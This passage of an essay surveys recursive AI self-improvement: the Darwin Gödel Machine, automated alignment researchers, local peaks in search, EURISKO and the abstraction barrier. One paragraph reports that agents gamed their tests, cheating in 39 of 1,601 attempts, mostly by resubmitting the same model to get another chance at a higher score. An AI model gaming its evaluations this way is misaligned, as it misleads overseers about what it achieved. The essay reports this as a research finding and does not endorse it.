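The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. It began as a simple coding agent, a language model with two tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, chooses a new feature and adds it to its own code. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent could edit files more precisely, and it made several attempts at each task and chose one of them.

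AI models have since come close to human level on SWE-bench, so the experiment's scores are out of date, but one of its comparisons is still informative. When the original agent made all the changes, instead of the improved agents modifying themselves, the gains soon tapered off. So the improvements made the system better at improving itself, although the underlying language model never changed.

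A better model can also replace the old one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. AlphaEvolve also does better with stronger models. Both systems are therefore extendible methods in Chalmers's sense, at least as long as better models keep becoming available.

Later systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), one called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform as a group. This can favour an agent with a mediocre score if its descendants do well.

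The automated alignment researchers worked on problems such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and posted the result on a shared forum. On average, the copies beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

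The human ideas came from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their proposals. The AI's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of testing many ideas than for the quality of any one of them.

Claude Opus 4.8 did not improve itself in these runs, but another experiment came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself, testing more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set brought the model to 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training improved the model's behaviour, not its ability, but the result suggests that an AI can usefully train a successor somewhat stronger than itself.

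The agents sometimes exploited their tests, which is a small case of the evaluation problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model for another chance at a higher score.

### Local peaks and gaps

Suppose one part of a program writes data and another reads it. A new data format would make the program faster, but changing only the writer or only the reader breaks the program. A search that changes one part at a time and keeps only improvements will never adopt the new format. It has reached a local peak, where every small change makes the program worse even though a better design exists further away.

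The search could change both parts at once, but this gets harder as more parts have to match. If ten parts must change together and each has ten possible versions, only one combination in ten billion may work. Without any clue to which one, the search has to go through the combinations exhaustively.

Keeping some weaker designs helps. In the line of agents that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, two scored below their parents, in rounds 4 and 56, and later agents built on those versions to beat all their predecessors. A system that always modified its latest version did worse. But the machine's archive keeps only agents that can still edit code, so it can't help where every path to a better design passes through versions that don't work at all.

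The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman gave a reason to expect such gaps between minds. *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (Sloman, 1984) argues that this space has many discontinuities, where one design has an ability that its neighbour lacks altogether, rather than a single line between things with minds and things without. For example, a system that stores its experiences but can't look them up uses resources on storage and gains nothing, so a search that requires every step to bring a benefit is unlikely to add storage first.

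But Sloman was comparing kinds of minds, not methods of search. A discontinuity stops a search only if no single change can cross it, and an engineer can add storage and retrieval in one change. His argument makes it likely that small steps will miss some designs, but it doesn't show that no search can reach them.

### The pull of the starting point

A search also tends to stay near the ideas it started with. In Chen and colleagues' work, 98% of the methods for sycophancy shared one basic approach, and 95% of those for power-seeking shared a different one. Both approaches came from the dominant research literature. The variety of ideas fell slightly during the runs even as the scores rose, so the agents had no obvious reason to try other approaches.

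To see what the ordinary search was missing, Chen and colleagues had two more agents submit only methods that an AI judge considered new. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from about 40 to 65, well above those of the best human ideas. The new methods matched or beat the familiar ones on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, the new method for power-seeking was much better than the familiar one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse. The ordinary search had therefore missed at least one region of good methods.

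The Foresight Institute's essay takes this dependence much further, arguing that everything AIs think of will descend from human ideas and that AIs will follow the same path as human science, only sooner. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it, because a shared origin can lead to many different paths, as it did for animals, which all descend from single cells.

### Why EURISKO stalled

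In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, could also revise its own rules of thumb. Hall (2007) says in *Self-improving AI* that both appeared to work well and then "ran out of steam". After decades of similar disappointments, many AI researchers called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

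Hall argues that search limits a program's progress, because each discovery adds a building block and so increases the number of things the program could try next. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Unless the program gets better at choosing among them, each new discovery takes more computing than the last.

Hall also considers an argument from bias, meaning a learner's built-in assumptions about where good answers lie. Strong assumptions make learning faster, but they exclude more possibilities and make it easier to get stuck on a local peak. Genewein and colleagues agree that if a system's assumptions exclude the best answers, more computing won't recover them, and progress then requires a different kind of system.

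Hall still concludes that open-ended self-improvement is possible, citing evolution and science as precedents, as the Foresight Institute's essay does. Evolution may have kept going partly because of the genetic code, in which small changes to the genes can produce interesting changes in the animal. A good way of encoding designs can therefore let a search cross a gap between designs in a single step.

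Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others start from different ones, and Hall sees no upper limit on what the whole community can learn. Nobody has met a limit so far, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Hall expects any take-off to be slower than some people feared, because unlimited feedback would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

### The abstraction barrier

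Language models know far more than EURISKO did, but nearly all of that knowledge comes from people. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has proposed that this creates an "abstraction barrier". Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, describe it as the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing can combine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't form them, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes the related argument that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion should explain how the process would generate new conceptual frameworks, which it expects to remain human work for the foreseeable future.

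Recent mathematics, including the October algorithm for 3-SAT, is evidence against a broad version of this view. But the 3-SAT problem was already stated in human concepts, and the answer could be checked exactly, so the result doesn't show whether an AI could arrive at a concept such as force from raw observations.

Even if the barrier is real, there are ways around it and around local peaks, such as making larger jumps. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, changed 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. A language model that understands a program can change both the code that writes a data format and the code that reads it in one step. It is less likely to cross a gap when it has no information about what is on the other side.

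Another approach is to use many searchers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if each AI stayed near human level, millions of them could divide up hard problems as companies and research fields do. Sharing results seems to help. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the shared forum lowered the automated researchers' score from 23% to 17% of the possible improvement. But copies of one model are less varied than a scientific community, and giving five of them different human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

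New data can also restart progress. An AI that acts in the world and observes the results can learn things no human has written down, though only as fast as its experiments run. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that training a model to reproduce its own output does not in itself improve it, but that a small amount of outside evidence may be enough to correct it. Even if the share of outside evidence shrinks towards zero, the total correction can grow without limit, like the sum of the shrinking gains in Yampolskiy's series.

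These methods strengthen the weak reading, since each helps a search reach better designs that it would otherwise miss. But a guided search saves time only by leaving most designs untested, so it can't support the strong reading. Adding searchers would not extend exhaustive search past 50 characters, because that limit already assumes all the computing that physics seems to allow.
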